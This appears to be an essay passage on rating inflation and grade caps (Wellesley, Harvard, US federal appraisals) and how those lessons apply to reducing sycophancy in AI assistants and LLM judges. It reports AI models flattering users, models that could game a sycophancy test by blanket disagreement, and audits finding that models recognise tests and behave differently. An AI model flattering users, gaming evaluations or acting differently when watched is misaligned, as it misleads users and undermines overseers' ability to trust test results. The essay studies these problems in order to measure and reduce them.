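Wellesley College provides better evidence of a cap's effects because its cap required little change in some departments. From 2004, the average grade in most introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students could not exceed B+, or 3.33 on a four-point scale. Grades in economics and the sciences were already about that low, but many humanities and other social science departments had to lower theirs. Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana compared how the two groups of departments changed.

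Professors complied mainly by spreading out grades that had bunched at the top, so the cap reduced compression as well as the average grade. It had little effect on who received the highest honours, but it affected who graduated magna cum laude, the level below.

The cap also reduced enrolments and majors in the departments that had to lower their grades, compared with the others, and widened racial gaps in grades there. Students also rated professors lower, which may have made it harder for those professors to keep grading strictly. The study had no independent measure of what grade each student deserved, so it can't show how much more accurate the new grades were. Anyone who makes feedback stricter in only one place risks a similar loss of users, since those who dislike it can go elsewhere, much as drivers can choose a more lenient garage.

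### The US government's new cap

For many years, US rules prohibited forced distributions of ratings for federal employees. In 2023, 96% of senior executives received top ratings and less than 1% were rated below "fully successful", according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal HR Office Moves to Curb High Scores for Senior Staff* (2025). FedManager's *Federal Employee Performance Ratings Get Major Overhaul Under New OPM Rule* reports that 43% of other federal staff received a 5 out of 5 in 2024.

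The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets personnel rules for federal agencies, lifted the ban for senior executives first. *Issuance of Regulations on Assuring Responsive and Accountable Federal Executive Management* (Kupor, 2025) set a 30% cap on high ratings, but only for agencies with at least five career executives. OPM then removed the ban for most other employees, effective August 6, 2026 (Kupor, 2026, *Issuance of Regulations on Performance Appraisal for General Schedule, Prevailing Rate*).

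By October 2026, federal agencies had to limit ratings of 4 and 5 to 40% of employees for the fiscal year that had just ended. Agencies must calculate the percentage separately for executives and other staff, according to a NASA memo reprinted by Cowing (2026) in *NASA FY26 Performance Expectations and Standards*. According to Federal News Network's *OPM sets 40% cap on high performance ratings for federal employees* (2026), OPM calls the limit "a ceiling, not a target" and expects bigger bonuses for the smaller group at the top. The cap is a drastic change, because more than 40% of non-executive staff had been rated 5.

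OPM's *Changes to Performance Management*, a template for briefing employees, sets out the procedure. The supervisor first gives a preliminary rating without considering the cap, then ranks the employees. A panel of senior staff compares the ratings and rankings across a larger group and decides the final ratings within the cap. Keeping the preliminary rating is sensible because it lets an agency see how many people the cap moved down. But a supervisor who expects the panel to cut some ratings may still inflate the preliminary ones.

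OPM says agencies will apply the cap to larger groups, so employees won't compete with their teammates. This would avoid the worst of the ten-team problem. But the same template allows caps for separate parts of an agency, and the problem returns if those parts are small. Heckman (2026), in *‘A rushed and complicated system.’ Federal employees say they’re in the dark*, describes managers "playing a numbers game" and a risk of setting teammates against each other.

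The cap also does nothing about leniency towards weak employees, which another change may increase. OPM is abolishing the rating of 2 from the next appraisal year. A supervisor whose employee deserves a 2 will have to choose between a 3 ("fully successful") and a 1, which can lead to a formal improvement plan, and many supervisors will probably choose the 3.

The rules remain contested. Unions sued over OPM's changes in August (Wagner, 2026, *Unions*). A whistleblower alleged that the US immigration service had imposed a forced distribution in 2025, months before the government lifted the ban, and that it artificially lowered employees' ratings (Wagner, 2026, *'It's The Price is Right'*).

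### Harvard's limit on A grades

At Harvard, A's rose from a third of all grades in 2010 to over 60% in 2025, according to Axios' *Harvard votes on limiting "A" grades* (2026). In May 2026, the faculty voted 458 to 201 to limit A's in undergraduate courses from fall 2027. CBS News' *Harvard will cap number of A grades awarded* reports that the faculty rejected a proposal to let courses opt out, and that Harvard will reassess the policy after three years.

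Harvard faculty voted to limit A's in each undergraduate course to 20% of the students plus four more. WBUR's *Harvard faculty votes to limit A's in undergrad courses* (2026) explains that the extra four give small seminars more flexibility.

| Students in the course | A's allowed | Share of the course |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 80 | 20 | 25% |
| 200 | 44 | 22% |

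The formula has no effect on courses with five students or fewer and becomes strict only in large ones, where chance matters less. But it doesn't help a large course whose students are all strong. The editorial board of the student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson, makes this objection in *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026), using advanced mathematics and physics courses as examples. It argues that a common standard for grades doesn't require a common distribution.

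GBH's *Harvard limits number of students who get A grades* (2026) notes that Harvard's cap on A's doesn't limit A-minuses. In a course of 80, a professor could give 20 A's and 60 A-minuses, for an average of about 3.75 out of 4. The cap will make an A more informative, but it can't stop professors from giving weak students an A-minus.

The policy starts in 2027, but a dean has urged faculty to follow it before then. The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms, Arts and Performance-Based Classes Prepare to 'Nudge'* (2026) reports that some music and other performance courses are replacing "vibes-based" grading with more concrete measures, while others are considering dropping letter grades. So a cap can push raters to define good work more clearly or to stop rating it.

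### Why an assistant shouldn't have a quota

An AI assistant that reviews a business plan is given only that plan, so it has no group to rank. A developer could create one by limiting high scores across all users, for example to 20% of the plans reviewed each day. But a founder's score would then depend on other people's plans. Her café plan might get an 8 on a quiet Sunday and a 6 on the day a business school's assignments are due. She wants to know whether the café is likely to survive, and the other plans submitted that day don't affect that.

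A quota in training would have similar problems. Suppose the developer penalises the assistant whenever more than 20% of its scores in a batch are 9 or higher. The assistant could satisfy this rule by turning 9s into 8s, as a professor can turn A's into A-minuses. It could also keep the scores low and put the praise into the wording.

Preference training already uses forced comparisons, but labellers compare replies and can prefer a flattering one. Someone has to compare a plan with other plans to correct the verdict on it.

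### Comparing a draft with reference drafts

A developer can build a fixed set of reference drafts that experts have scored confidentially, and have an LLM judge compare each new draft with them. A café plan judged better than the references scored 2 and 3 but worse than those scored 5 and 6 should score about 4. Its score doesn't depend on other users' drafts, because the references stay the same.

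Comparison removes a judge's general leniency, as an extension of the formula for preference training shows. Let *q* be the quality of the new draft and *r* that of the reference. The judge adds *s* points to everything out of leniency, and *b* points for each unit of polish. The new draft has polish *p* and the reference has polish *p′*. The chance that the judge prefers the new draft is then

σ( (q + s + bp) − (r + s + bp′) ) = σ( q − r + b(p − p′) ).

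The leniency, *s*, cancels out, so a judge that overrates all drafts equally will still rank the new one correctly. The preference for polish, *b*, cancels out only if both drafts are equally polished. If two plans are equally good but the new one has one more unit of polish, a judge with *b* = 1 will prefer the new plan 73% of the time. Reference drafts should therefore include polished weak plans and unpolished strong ones.

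Favouritism towards the user doesn't cancel out either, because it raises the judge's opinion of only one of the two drafts. So the judge still has to compare them without knowing who wrote which.

Four comparisons are enough to place a draft among 15 references ranked by quality. The judge can compare the draft with the middle reference first, then with the middle one of the better or worse half, and so on. Judges often favour a draft because it comes first or second, so making each comparison in both orders is safer and brings the total to eight requests. If the two orders give different winners, the system can treat the draft and the reference as tied. An early mistake can send the draft to the wrong half, so the system should also compare the draft again with the references nearest its final place.

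### Pairwise and absolute scoring by LLM judges

Whether judges do better comparing two pieces of work (pairwise scoring) or scoring one at a time (absolute scoring) depends on the judge and on what might mislead it. Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2024), in *LLM Comparative Assessment*, found that moderately sized open models judged generated text better by comparing pairs than by giving scores. They also found that the models had strong biases towards one position in the pair.

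In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found that pairwise scoring is much more vulnerable than absolute scoring to features unrelated to quality. When they added such features, chosen because the judge was biased toward them, to weaker answers, the judge's preference reversed in about 35% of cases with pairwise scoring and 9% with absolute scoring.

This difference may come partly from the form of the verdict. When two answers are close in quality, a small bias is enough to change the winner, while an absolute score may stay at 7 out of 10. The result is still a warning for developers who train on comparisons, because training will reinforce whatever features win them, and confident language and neat headings are easy to add to a business plan.

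These studies don't settle which method would work best for reviewing plans, but a developer can test both on the same anchor set, using weak plans with added polish and strong plans without it. Pairwise scoring is more promising if the main fault is general leniency or compression. In the earlier example, the assistant gave both draft A and draft B a 6, while experts gave them a 2 and a 4. A direct comparison might reveal that difference. Absolute scoring with a detailed rubric is safer if the judge is easily swayed by style. If a developer uses both methods, a plan that gets very different results from the two probably needs an expert's opinion.

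Forced choice might help here too. A judge could choose which of two equally positive statements better describes a plan, such as "it explains its main costs" or "it has an original idea". Since both are compliments, general leniency wouldn't favour either. A developer would have to check that the choices predict experts' scores, and the assistant would still need a separate list of faults to give useful feedback.

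### Checking scores across many conversations

A developer can check the spread of scores across thousands of conversations without changing any user's score to fit a quota. If 70% of business plans get an 8 or higher, the developer can have experts score a random sample to see whether that share is too high.

Suppose the experts give an 8 or higher to 20% of a sample of 200 plans. The true share is then probably between about 14% and 26%, so chance can't explain the assistant's 70%. If the experts instead give high scores to about 70% of the plans, as the assistant does, a cap would only make accurate scores wrong.

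An assistant could match the experts' share by giving an 8 to a random 20% of plans. The developer therefore also needs to compare the two sets of scores plan by plan, and to repeat the check for different kinds of users and work.

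## Training raters and defining the points of the scale

Training is meant to change how managers judge the work, whereas a cap only limits the ratings they can give. Psychologists have mainly tested two kinds of training. Rater error training warns raters about leniency, halo and similar errors. Frame-of-reference training teaches them a shared standard through practice on examples with agreed scores.

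### Warning raters about leniency

*The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training* (Stamoulis, 1990) traces rater error training to the 1940s, when trainers defined halo and leniency and told raters to avoid them. Later trainers added videos, practice and charts of badly distributed ratings. Many studies found that the training reduced these errors, but researchers usually inferred the errors from the ratings alone, taking a lower average as evidence of less leniency.

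Before 1981, only three published studies had checked whether error training made ratings more accurate, and none found that it did. One of them, Bernardin and Pence (1980), found that trained raters gave lower ratings but were less accurate than untrained raters. They had apparently learned to give lower ratings regardless of the quality of the work.

Suppose half of a company's managers rate everyone a point too high and the other half rate correctly. If a warning makes every manager take off a point, the average rating goes from half a point too high to half a point too low. The average size of the errors is still half a point, but the managers who used to rate correctly now make them.

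Some of the evidence is more positive. McNeal describes a meta-analysis by Woehr and Huffcutt (1994) in which telling raters about rating errors and asking them to avoid them reduced leniency by 0.21 standard deviations and improved some other measures. The harm may come mainly from teaching people what a set of ratings should look like, because they then force their own ratings to match. But the meta-analysis measured leniency by how heavily ratings bunched at the high end, and an accurate manager's ratings would also bunch there if most of the weak employees had already left.

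### Teaching a shared standard

Bernardin and Buckley proposed frame-of-reference training in 1981. Sessions vary, but a typical one goes like this:

1. The trainer explains which aspects of the job to rate, and the trainees read the rating scales.
2. The trainer describes what poor, average and excellent performance look like on each aspect.
3. The trainees rate a practice case, usually a video or a written description of someone at work, and give their reasons.
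4. The trainer reveals the agreed scores and explains them.
5. The group discusses where its ratings differed from those scores, then tries another case.

Woehr and Huffcutt found that this training improved accuracy by 0.83 standard deviations across six studies. It improved their measure of leniency by only 0.15, slightly less than error training did. A developer who looked only at leniency would therefore wrongly choose error training.

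In *Rater training revisited*, Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012) updated the analysis with over four times as many studies. They divided accuracy into several parts, and McNeal reports the results.

| What the raters got more right | Improvement, in standard deviations | Results combined |
|---|---|---|
| The overall level of their ratings | 0.41 | 21 |
| Differences between ratees | 0.45 | 20 |
| Differences between aspects of the job | 0.49 | 18 |
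| Each ratee's own strengths and weaknesses | 0.44 | 28 |
| What the ratees actually did | 0.88 | 9 |

The first row matters most for leniency because it compares the level of the ratings with the correct level. If accuracy follows a bell curve, an improvement of 0.41 would put the average trained rater ahead of about 66% of untrained ones. The other rows show that the training also helps raters tell good work from bad, which subtracting a point from every score can't do.

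### Comparing the two in one experiment

Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, gave 108 undergraduates error training, training in the standard, a mixture of both, or no training. The students rated videos of actors playing managers who talk to a problem employee. The average of fourteen experts' ratings served as the correct score for each performance.

The two main programmes lasted 90 minutes each and used the same rating scales and the same two practice videos. After practising, one group discussed errors such as leniency and how to avoid them. The other discussed what effective and ineffective managers do, and learned how close their ratings were to the correct scores. All the students then rated six new videos.

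Training in the standard made ratings more accurate and less lenient. Error training reduced halo but had no effect on leniency or accuracy. Both groups practised on the same videos, so practice alone can't explain the difference. The mixed programme produced less accurate ratings than training in the standard alone. Warnings about errors could have reduced accuracy, but the mixed programme also had to cover both subjects in the same 90 minutes.

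Pulakos had to remove two of the seven aspects of the job after a trial run because trainees couldn't tell the levels of performance apart. Someone writing a rubric for business plans could use the same test. If people who have read the rubric can't agree on what separates a 4 from a 6 for originality, the rubric should define those scores more clearly or leave originality out.

A lecture on the standard may not be enough. Bernardin and Pence also tried an early form of frame-of-reference training, in which students discussed good and bad performance for 45 minutes but didn't practise on scored cases. These students rated more accurately than those given error training, but no more accurately than untrained students. Later experiments give conflicting results on how much the practice itself contributes.

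### Raters who already know the standard

In the formula from the research on pay, a supervisor's rating is their best estimate of performance plus an increase that depends on what the employee gains from the rating. Training can correct the estimate, but it doesn't change the employee's raise or how much the supervisor cares about it. It should therefore help supervisors who misjudge performance more than those who inflate ratings for the employee's benefit.

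Suppose an employee deserves a 2 and two supervisors each add one point out of sympathy. The first supervisor thinks missed deadlines are normal, estimates a 4 and gives a 5. After training, this supervisor estimates a 2 and gives a 3. The second already knows the work deserves a 2, and gives a 3 both before and after training.

Bernardin and Buckley intended the training for people whose standards differ from their organisation's. Stamoulis tested whether those people benefit more from it and found no such difference in accuracy. His results therefore support the training but not this explanation of why it works. In his study, the training improved every part of accuracy except the overall level of the ratings, which is the part that matters most for leniency.

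We can probably learn little from the effect sizes about managers who inflate ratings on purpose. In five of the six early experiments that Stamoulis reviews, the raters were undergraduates, who had no raise to protect or employee to face. Training might still help some of these managers indirectly. In Padgett's study, managers felt freer to be honest when they could point to specific examples of the employee's work, and a clear standard makes such examples easier to find.

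An assistant can have either problem, and having it score the same plan blind shows which. If the blind score is also too high, a better rubric or scored examples could help. If the score is too high only when the author is present, the assistant can already apply the standard, so using the blind score or changing the training reward is more promising.

### Describing each point on the scale

Instead of training raters, a company can improve the rating form. A behaviourally anchored scale defines its points with examples of behaviour. On a scale for business plans, a 2 for finances might read "leaves out a major cost, such as rent", and an 8 might read "includes every major cost and gives a source for each".

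A mixed-standard scale hides the order of the points. The rater sees descriptions of good, average and poor work for several qualities, all shuffled together, and says whether the employee is better than, equal to or worse than each one. As with forced choice, raters find it harder to inflate a rating when they can't see which answers add up to a high score.

Neither behaviourally anchored nor mixed-standard scales solved the problem of leniency. In *An empirical comparison of the relative effects of rater response biases on three rating scale formats* (1974), 30 graduate students rated three professors on scales with and without behavioural anchors, and the ratings were lenient on every scale. Borman's *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1979) tested five promising formats together with training to reduce rating errors. The training reduced halo but did not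 make the ratings more accurate. Mixed-standard scales look somewhat better in one respect, because in two law enforcement organisations the leniency of ratings on them depended less on matters unrelated to performance.

By 1977, Bernardin had decided that nothing conclusive could be said about which rating format was best, and that "further research in this area would probably only substantiate this". In 1980, Landy and Farr called for a halt to research on rating formats, and most psychologists complied.

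Behavioural anchors aren't always easier to use, either. Heneman found that people rated traits more accurately than behaviours, perhaps because they remember others as "careful" or "friendly" rather than as a list of things they did. He considered the result tentative.

Pulakos suggests that the format alone changes so little because people given a new form keep using their own idea of good work. In her experiment, the anchored scale served as the teaching material for the training. Hoffman, Gorman and colleagues (2012), in *Evidence for the Effectiveness of an Alternative Multisource Performance Rating Methodology*, tried to build some of the training into the form itself, using what they call frame-of-reference scales.

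### Counterparts for an AI assistant

Each of these methods has a rough equivalent for a language model.

| Method for human raters | Nearest equivalent for a model |
|---|---|
| Warning against leniency | A prompt such as "Be brutally honest" |
| Behavioural anchors | A rubric that describes each score |
| Practice cases with agreed scores | Scored examples in the prompt |
| Practice with feedback | Fine-tuning on scored examples |

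A model reads its whole prompt every time, so it may use a written rubric more reliably than a manager uses a form. But scored examples in a prompt only show the model the right answers, whereas a trainee first attempts a rating and then finds out where it went wrong. Fine-tuning is closer to how a trainee learns, because it adjusts the model when its output differs from the agreed score.

### Telling a judge to be stricter

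The instruction "Be brutally honest" pushes a model to lower its scores but doesn't specify by how much, or for which plans. A model that takes two points off every plan may give the weak café plan the score it deserves but score a strong plan unfairly low. The risk is real, since some models in Furtmann and Gerard's study already recommended major revisions almost half the time when they reviewed corrected research methods.

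*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a close equivalent of error training. An LLM judge rated the quality of 54 codebases from 1 to 5 and scored some seriously flawed ones too high. It gave one program 4 for robustness because the code looked tidy. A human expert gave it 1 because it never released the memory it used and would eventually crash.

Wahi then changed the judge's instructions over several rounds.

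| Change to the judge | Exact matches out of 54 | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| Stricter definitions aimed at leniency | 24 | 0.69 |
| Score limits for one kind of memory fault | 25 | 0.69 |
| Added steps for checking its reasoning | 24 | 0.65 |
| Score limits for another kind of memory fault | 23 | 0.72 |
| Reasons before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

The stricter definitions didn't help. The figures don't show whether the average score fell, so the judge may have marked down the wrong code or ignored the change. One of Wahi's examples suggests why strictness wasn't enough. The judge identified that a program silently discarded its own errors, but praised this as "defensive". It treated a fault as a strength, much like a supervisor who thinks missed deadlines are normal.

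The evidence is thin, though. Most of the rounds differ by only one or two programs. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 collections, and a model tuned to agree with them scored the rest, so a "match" often means agreement with another model. To test honesty prompts directly, researchers could give an assistant weak and strong drafts, with and without "be brutally honest", and compare all its scores with those of experts.

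### Reasons before the score

Wahi's only clear improvement came from having the judge write its reasons before its score, with no change to the rubric. Exact matches rose from 23 in the previous round to 28. Compared with the original rubric, that is only three more, but the average error also fell from 0.67 to 0.57.

A model that gives its score first can't base it on reasons it hasn't written yet, and it tends to write reasons that justify the score. If it writes the reasons first, it has already listed the missing rent and wages when it chooses a number.

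Pulakos describes an experiment by Bernardin and Walter (1977) in which students who kept diaries of their instructor's teaching later rated with less leniency and halo than students who didn't, although both groups had received error training. The diaries gave them a record to rate from instead of a general impression.

Developers should have assistants write their reasons before giving a score by default, since this adds almost no work. It may help less with models that already reason at length before they answer, and it works only if the reasons are about the work being rated. An assistant that starts by listing a plan's strengths may give it a high score as a result, so it is safer to have it list the faults as well.

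### Scored examples and the middle of the scale

The best test of scored examples is in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, in which models scored clock faces drawn by older people. Drawing a clock is a common screening test for cognitive impairment. The scale runs from 0, for a drawing that nobody would recognise as a clock, to 5, for an accurate one. The paper used 597 drawings, about 100 for each score.

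With only a written rubric, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored within one point of the reference score 92% of the time, but it underused both ends of the scale. It gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0. It gave a 5 to only 22 of the 100 drawings that deserved one, and to 26 that deserved a 4.

The researchers then added 30 scored drawings to the prompt, five for each score.

| | Rubric only | Rubric and 30 examples |
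|---|---|---|
| Average size of error | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Correct when the drawing deserved a 0 | 35% | 41% |
| Correct when the drawing deserved a 5 | 22% | 52% |

The examples made the model's scores more accurate and helped it recognise far more of the excellent drawings, but it still overrated about 60% of the worst ones. This matters for stopping an assistant from overrating weak plans, because the average error can fall a good deal while the weakest work still gets too high a score.

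The researchers also suspected that medical language might be making the models cautious, so they removed it from the prompt. The average error rose to 0.82, evidently because the prompt no longer gave helpful context about what the score was for.

Fine-tuning did slightly better than putting examples in the prompt. An image model trained on tens of thousands of scored drawings had an average error of 0.52 and was less biased towards the middle of the scale. But its margin over GPT-5 with 30 examples is small enough to be due to chance. The image model could also only score clocks, so this comparison doesn't show how much fine-tuning would improve a general assistant's feedback on plans.

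A developer who tries this with business plans should include examples of every score, especially weak plans that look good. The experiment on answers about videos showed that sample verdicts can make a judge lenient if most of them are favourable.

### Rubric order, score labels and reference answers

Small details of a rubric can also change scores. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, began studying this after adding one example of a 4-point answer to a judge's prompt and seeing the scores of unrelated answers change. They then tested five judges on four collections of answers, scored from 1 to 5.

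In one test, listing the rubric's scores from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5 changed 20% to 24% of GPT-4o's scores, depending on the collection, and up to 46% of the scores from the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Using the letters A to E instead of numbers changed 18% to 20% of GPT-4o's scores.

Yet the judges hardly became more or less accurate. In the case where 46% of Qwen3-8B's scores changed, their correlation with human scores went from 0.51 to 0.52. There is therefore little to gain from searching for the best order, which also varied from judge to judge. A random order was usually worse. But a developer who reformats the rubric between two tests could mistake the format's effect for a change in the assistant. Scoring the anchor set again after every change to the prompt would reveal the format's effect.

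Adding a sample answer worth full marks to the prompt made more difference. It changed 35% to 49% of the scores and improved agreement with human scores. For GPT-4o, the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.60 on one collection and from 0.55 to 0.63 on another, although the higher figures also reflect a majority vote of three attempts. We can't tell from these correlations whether the judge became less lenient.

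Reference answers worth 1 to 4 points worked less well. Several judges tended to give new answers the same score as the reference. A single mediocre example seems to act as an anchor, while a full-mark answer shows the judge what to look for. The clock experiment avoided this problem by including examples of every score.

These judges are now old, and the larger ones were steadier than the smallest. Also, unlike an answer to a question with a standard answer, a café plan can be excellent without resembling the reference. A developer could include two or three very different plans worth full marks, so that the judge doesn't penalise a plan just for taking another approach.

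### What developers tell their models

Developers also set general standards for honesty, which apply to feedback with or without a rubric. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) introduced a training document that mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways, whereas the previous version listed principles. The constitution rules out even white lies but lets Claude choose a kind way to put something. In the terms used for the café plan, an assistant following it could praise the location first but couldn't call the plan strong.

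*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains how OpenAI reorganised its standard in October 2026. Honesty and transparency is one of five values, and the foundation is faithfulness to what people intend. The document treats a user's instructions as normally the clearest sign of what they value. This is difficult to apply when a founder writes "tell me this is great", because she is asking for flattery, but her real interest is probably in not losing her savings.

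Explaining the reasons for a standard resembles the fourth step of a frame-of-reference session, in which the trainer explains the agreed scores. But an assistant can't work out from a general commitment to honesty whether a café plan deserves a 3 or a 6. A model can sincerely overrate a plan, as the judge did when it praised the discarded errors. It therefore needs scored examples to judge plans accurately, as well as a commitment to honesty so that it reports what it concludes.

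### Training against sycophancy directly

A developer can also measure sycophancy and train the model to reduce it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten measurable faults in small open models, including sycophancy and deception. The agents' best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

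This is encouraging because it suggests developers can make fast progress on a fault once they have a good measure of it. But a model can score well on a test of sycophancy by disagreeing with users more often, whether or not they are wrong. That would repeat the mistake of error training, which reduced the errors researchers counted without making the ratings more accurate.

One way to avoid this is to train the assistant on scored examples. A developer could take plans that experts have scored and write two requests for each, one presenting the plan as the user's own and one attributing it to a stranger. Both versions would have the same correct score, and the set would include as many strong plans as weak ones. Fine-tuning on these examples would not reward the assistant for praising the author or for being harsh to everyone. To do well, it would have to learn what a good plan looks like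 and give the same score regardless of who wrote it.

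## Choosing remedies for an AI assistant and testing the result

Each remedy for over-endorsement addresses a particular cause. Blind scoring, for example, stops an assistant from favouring the user, but it doesn't help if the assistant overrates everybody's plans. A developer should therefore find out why the scores are too high before choosing a remedy, and one fairly simple test can identify the cause.

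### Four versions of each draft

1. Collect drafts with trusted expert scores. They should resemble what users really submit and include plenty of weak work. Set half of them aside.
2. Have the assistant score each remaining draft in four fresh conversations. One mentions no author, one attributes the draft to someone else, one attributes it to the user, and one adds that the user is hoping for good news.
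3. Compare the average scores to find out which change raises them.
4. Apply the remedy that acts on that change.
5. Repeat the test on the drafts set aside.

The four messages should contain the same draft, rubric and request for a score, and differ only in what they reveal about the author. If the assistant normally writes comments without a score, people who read only the comments can estimate the score those comments imply.

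The total inflation for a hopeful user is the sum of four differences:

(no author − experts) + (someone else − no author) + (user − someone else) + (hopeful user − user)

The first is general leniency, which does not depend on the author. The other three are the effects of mentioning an author at all, of the author being the user, and of the user's hopes.

The number of drafts determines how small a difference the test can detect. Suppose the gap between two versions varies from draft to draft with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With 100 drafts, the average gap has a standard error of 0.15, so an average gap of 1.4 points is clearly not due to chance, but one of 0.2 easily could be.

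The last step needs new drafts because a developer will probably try several prompts or training runs and keep the one that does best. Part of its lead will be luck with the drafts used for the comparison, and that part will disappear on new ones.

### Two invented cases

The figures for these two assistants are invented. Experts gave the drafts an average of 5.0 out of 10.

| What the assistant knows | Case A | Case B |
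|---|---|---|
| No author | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| Someone else wrote the draft | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| The user wrote it | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| The user wrote it and hopes it is good | 7.0 | 6.7 |

Both assistants give drafts a 6.6 when users present them as their own, so a developer who tested only that condition would think the assistants had the same fault. In case A, the assistant is nearly accurate when it doesn't know the author, but it adds 1.4 points when the draft is the user's own, so blind scoring is the first choice of remedy.

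In case B, the assistant scores work 1.4 points too high even when no author is mentioned, and the user's presence adds only 0.2. Blind scoring would lower the scores for users' work only from 6.6 to 6.4, so the assistant's standard needs correcting with an anchor set, scored examples or fine-tuning.

The wrong remedy can also do harm. If the developer in case A subtracted 1.4 points from every score, users' own drafts would average a reasonable 5.2, but their colleagues' drafts would average 3.8 when they deserve 5.0.

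In Case B, subtracting points from a score doesn't change the comments, so a user might read "this is a strong plan" next to a 5. The developer should correct the score before the assistant writes its reply, or train the assistant so that the score and the comments change together.

Many assistants will have both faults. For these, blind scoring should come first. It removes the increase caused by the user's presence, so a correction calculated beforehand from the scores given to users would be too large.

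| Result of the test | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|
| Scores are too high in all four versions | Correct the standard with anchor scores, scored examples or fine-tuning |
| Mentioning any author raises scores | Remove the author from the scoring request |
| Only the user's authorship raises scores | Blind scoring, then training on pairs that differ only in the author |
| The user's hopes raise scores further | Remove hopes and consequences from the scoring request |
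| Weak drafts score too high and strong ones too low | Provide more evidence about the draft, and examples of every score |
| Weak and strong drafts get much the same scores | Limit feedback to specific faults, or consult an expert |

### When the assistant can't tell which draft is better

The last row describes an assistant that lacks discernment. It may be willing to criticise, but it can't identify which drafts deserve criticism. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, found signs of this in some of the most capable models available in August.

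Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differ by at least two points. A model reads both proposals in a pair and must pick the one the researchers preferred.

Claude Fable 5 did best, with 60% correct. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would get 77%. Guessing would score 50% on average, with a standard error of about 5 points, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing, if at all. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models at general agentic tasks.

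Almost all the models tested scored within two standard deviations of chance, so a developer can't count on fixing poor discernment by switching to a model that does better on other tasks. But Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with human researchers.

No user was hoping to hear that their proposal was better, so flattery can't easily explain these results. One model wrote all the proposals, so a preference for its style shouldn't favour either side of a pair. Neither blind scoring nor an instruction to be honest would help a model that fails under these conditions.

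The results may not apply to business plans, and the researchers' preferences could be wrong, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seem to have given too much weight to how directly each proposal answered it. A judge of business plans could make a similar mistake by rewarding a plan that covers every heading in the rubric, even if the café would lose money.

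An assistant with this weakness can still be useful. The models in Furtmann and Gerard's study reliably caught definite errors in research methods, even though they often failed to recognise sound work. If an assistant can spot that a plan leaves out rent but can't tell which of two complete plans is better, it should report the omission and admit that it can't judge how promising the idea is.

TASTE also offers a way to get better expert scores for the first step of the test. Four researchers scored each group of proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. They also reported their confidence. Agreement was 53% before discussion and 68% among the revised scores that researchers were strongly confident in.

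Baig and colleagues measured agreement with the researchers in the other pair, so the improvement can't simply come from partners giving in to each other. Some of the original disagreements came from someone misreading a proposal, which a short conversation can easily fix.

Keeping only pairs with a clear difference in score raised estimated agreement further, to 77%. Such pairs suit a test of whether the assistant can recognise obvious differences. But a developer who discards every draft the experts disagree about won't know how the assistant handles difficult drafts, so those belong in a separate set.

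### Remedies that only seem to work

A remedy can bring the average score down to the experts' average without making feedback more accurate. Suppose experts give half the drafts a 3 and the other half a 7.

| | Weak drafts (experts: 3) | Strong drafts (experts: 7) | Average (experts: 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any remedy | 5.8 | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| After a remedy that makes the assistant harsher | 4.4 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
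| After a remedy that improves its judgement | 3.3 | 6.9 | 5.1 |

The harsher assistant has the better average, but it now underrates strong drafts that it used to score correctly, and it still overrates weak ones by 1.4 points. Warnings about leniency had a similar effect on some human raters. To detect this, the developer should report the average error separately for weak, middling and strong drafts.

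Separate averages can hide errors in how the assistant judges individual drafts. For instance, an assistant rewarded for a wide spread of scores might give lower and more varied scores that are no more informative.

The developer can test a remedy by taking pairs of drafts that experts scored at least two points apart and counting how often the assistant scores the better one higher. Neither subtracting the same amount from every score nor giving low scores at random can improve this figure. The developer should run the test without naming an author, so that it measures only the assistant's judgement.

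An assistant can also learn to sound blunt without changing its verdict. It might open with "I won't sugarcoat this", complain about the formatting and still conclude that the plan is ready for investors. An LLM judge rating whether the reply was "honest" or "critical" may reward the tone, and users may trust the conclusion more because the reply seems frank.

A better check is to show the reply to people who haven't seen the plan and ask what score it conveys and whether the founder should go ahead. If readers give the same answers for replies written before and after the remedy, the remedy has changed only the tone.

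If an assistant improves only on test prompts, the tests will show a false success, and this kind is the hardest to detect. The assistant may have learned to be cautious when a user writes "I wrote this" but still flatter one who writes "so I finally finished my plan!!" Rewording the test messages and spreading them over several turns would reveal this.

Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected something it did. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema points out, these figures don't show how much the behaviour changed or in which direction. A good test result might therefore overstate how candid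 a model is with ordinary users.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which reports pre-release tests of the company's models, describes a method that could help. OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations from users who had allowed this use of their data, had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the final reply, and automatically labelled the new replies for several kinds of bad behaviour. It did the same with the previous model and compared the rates of each.

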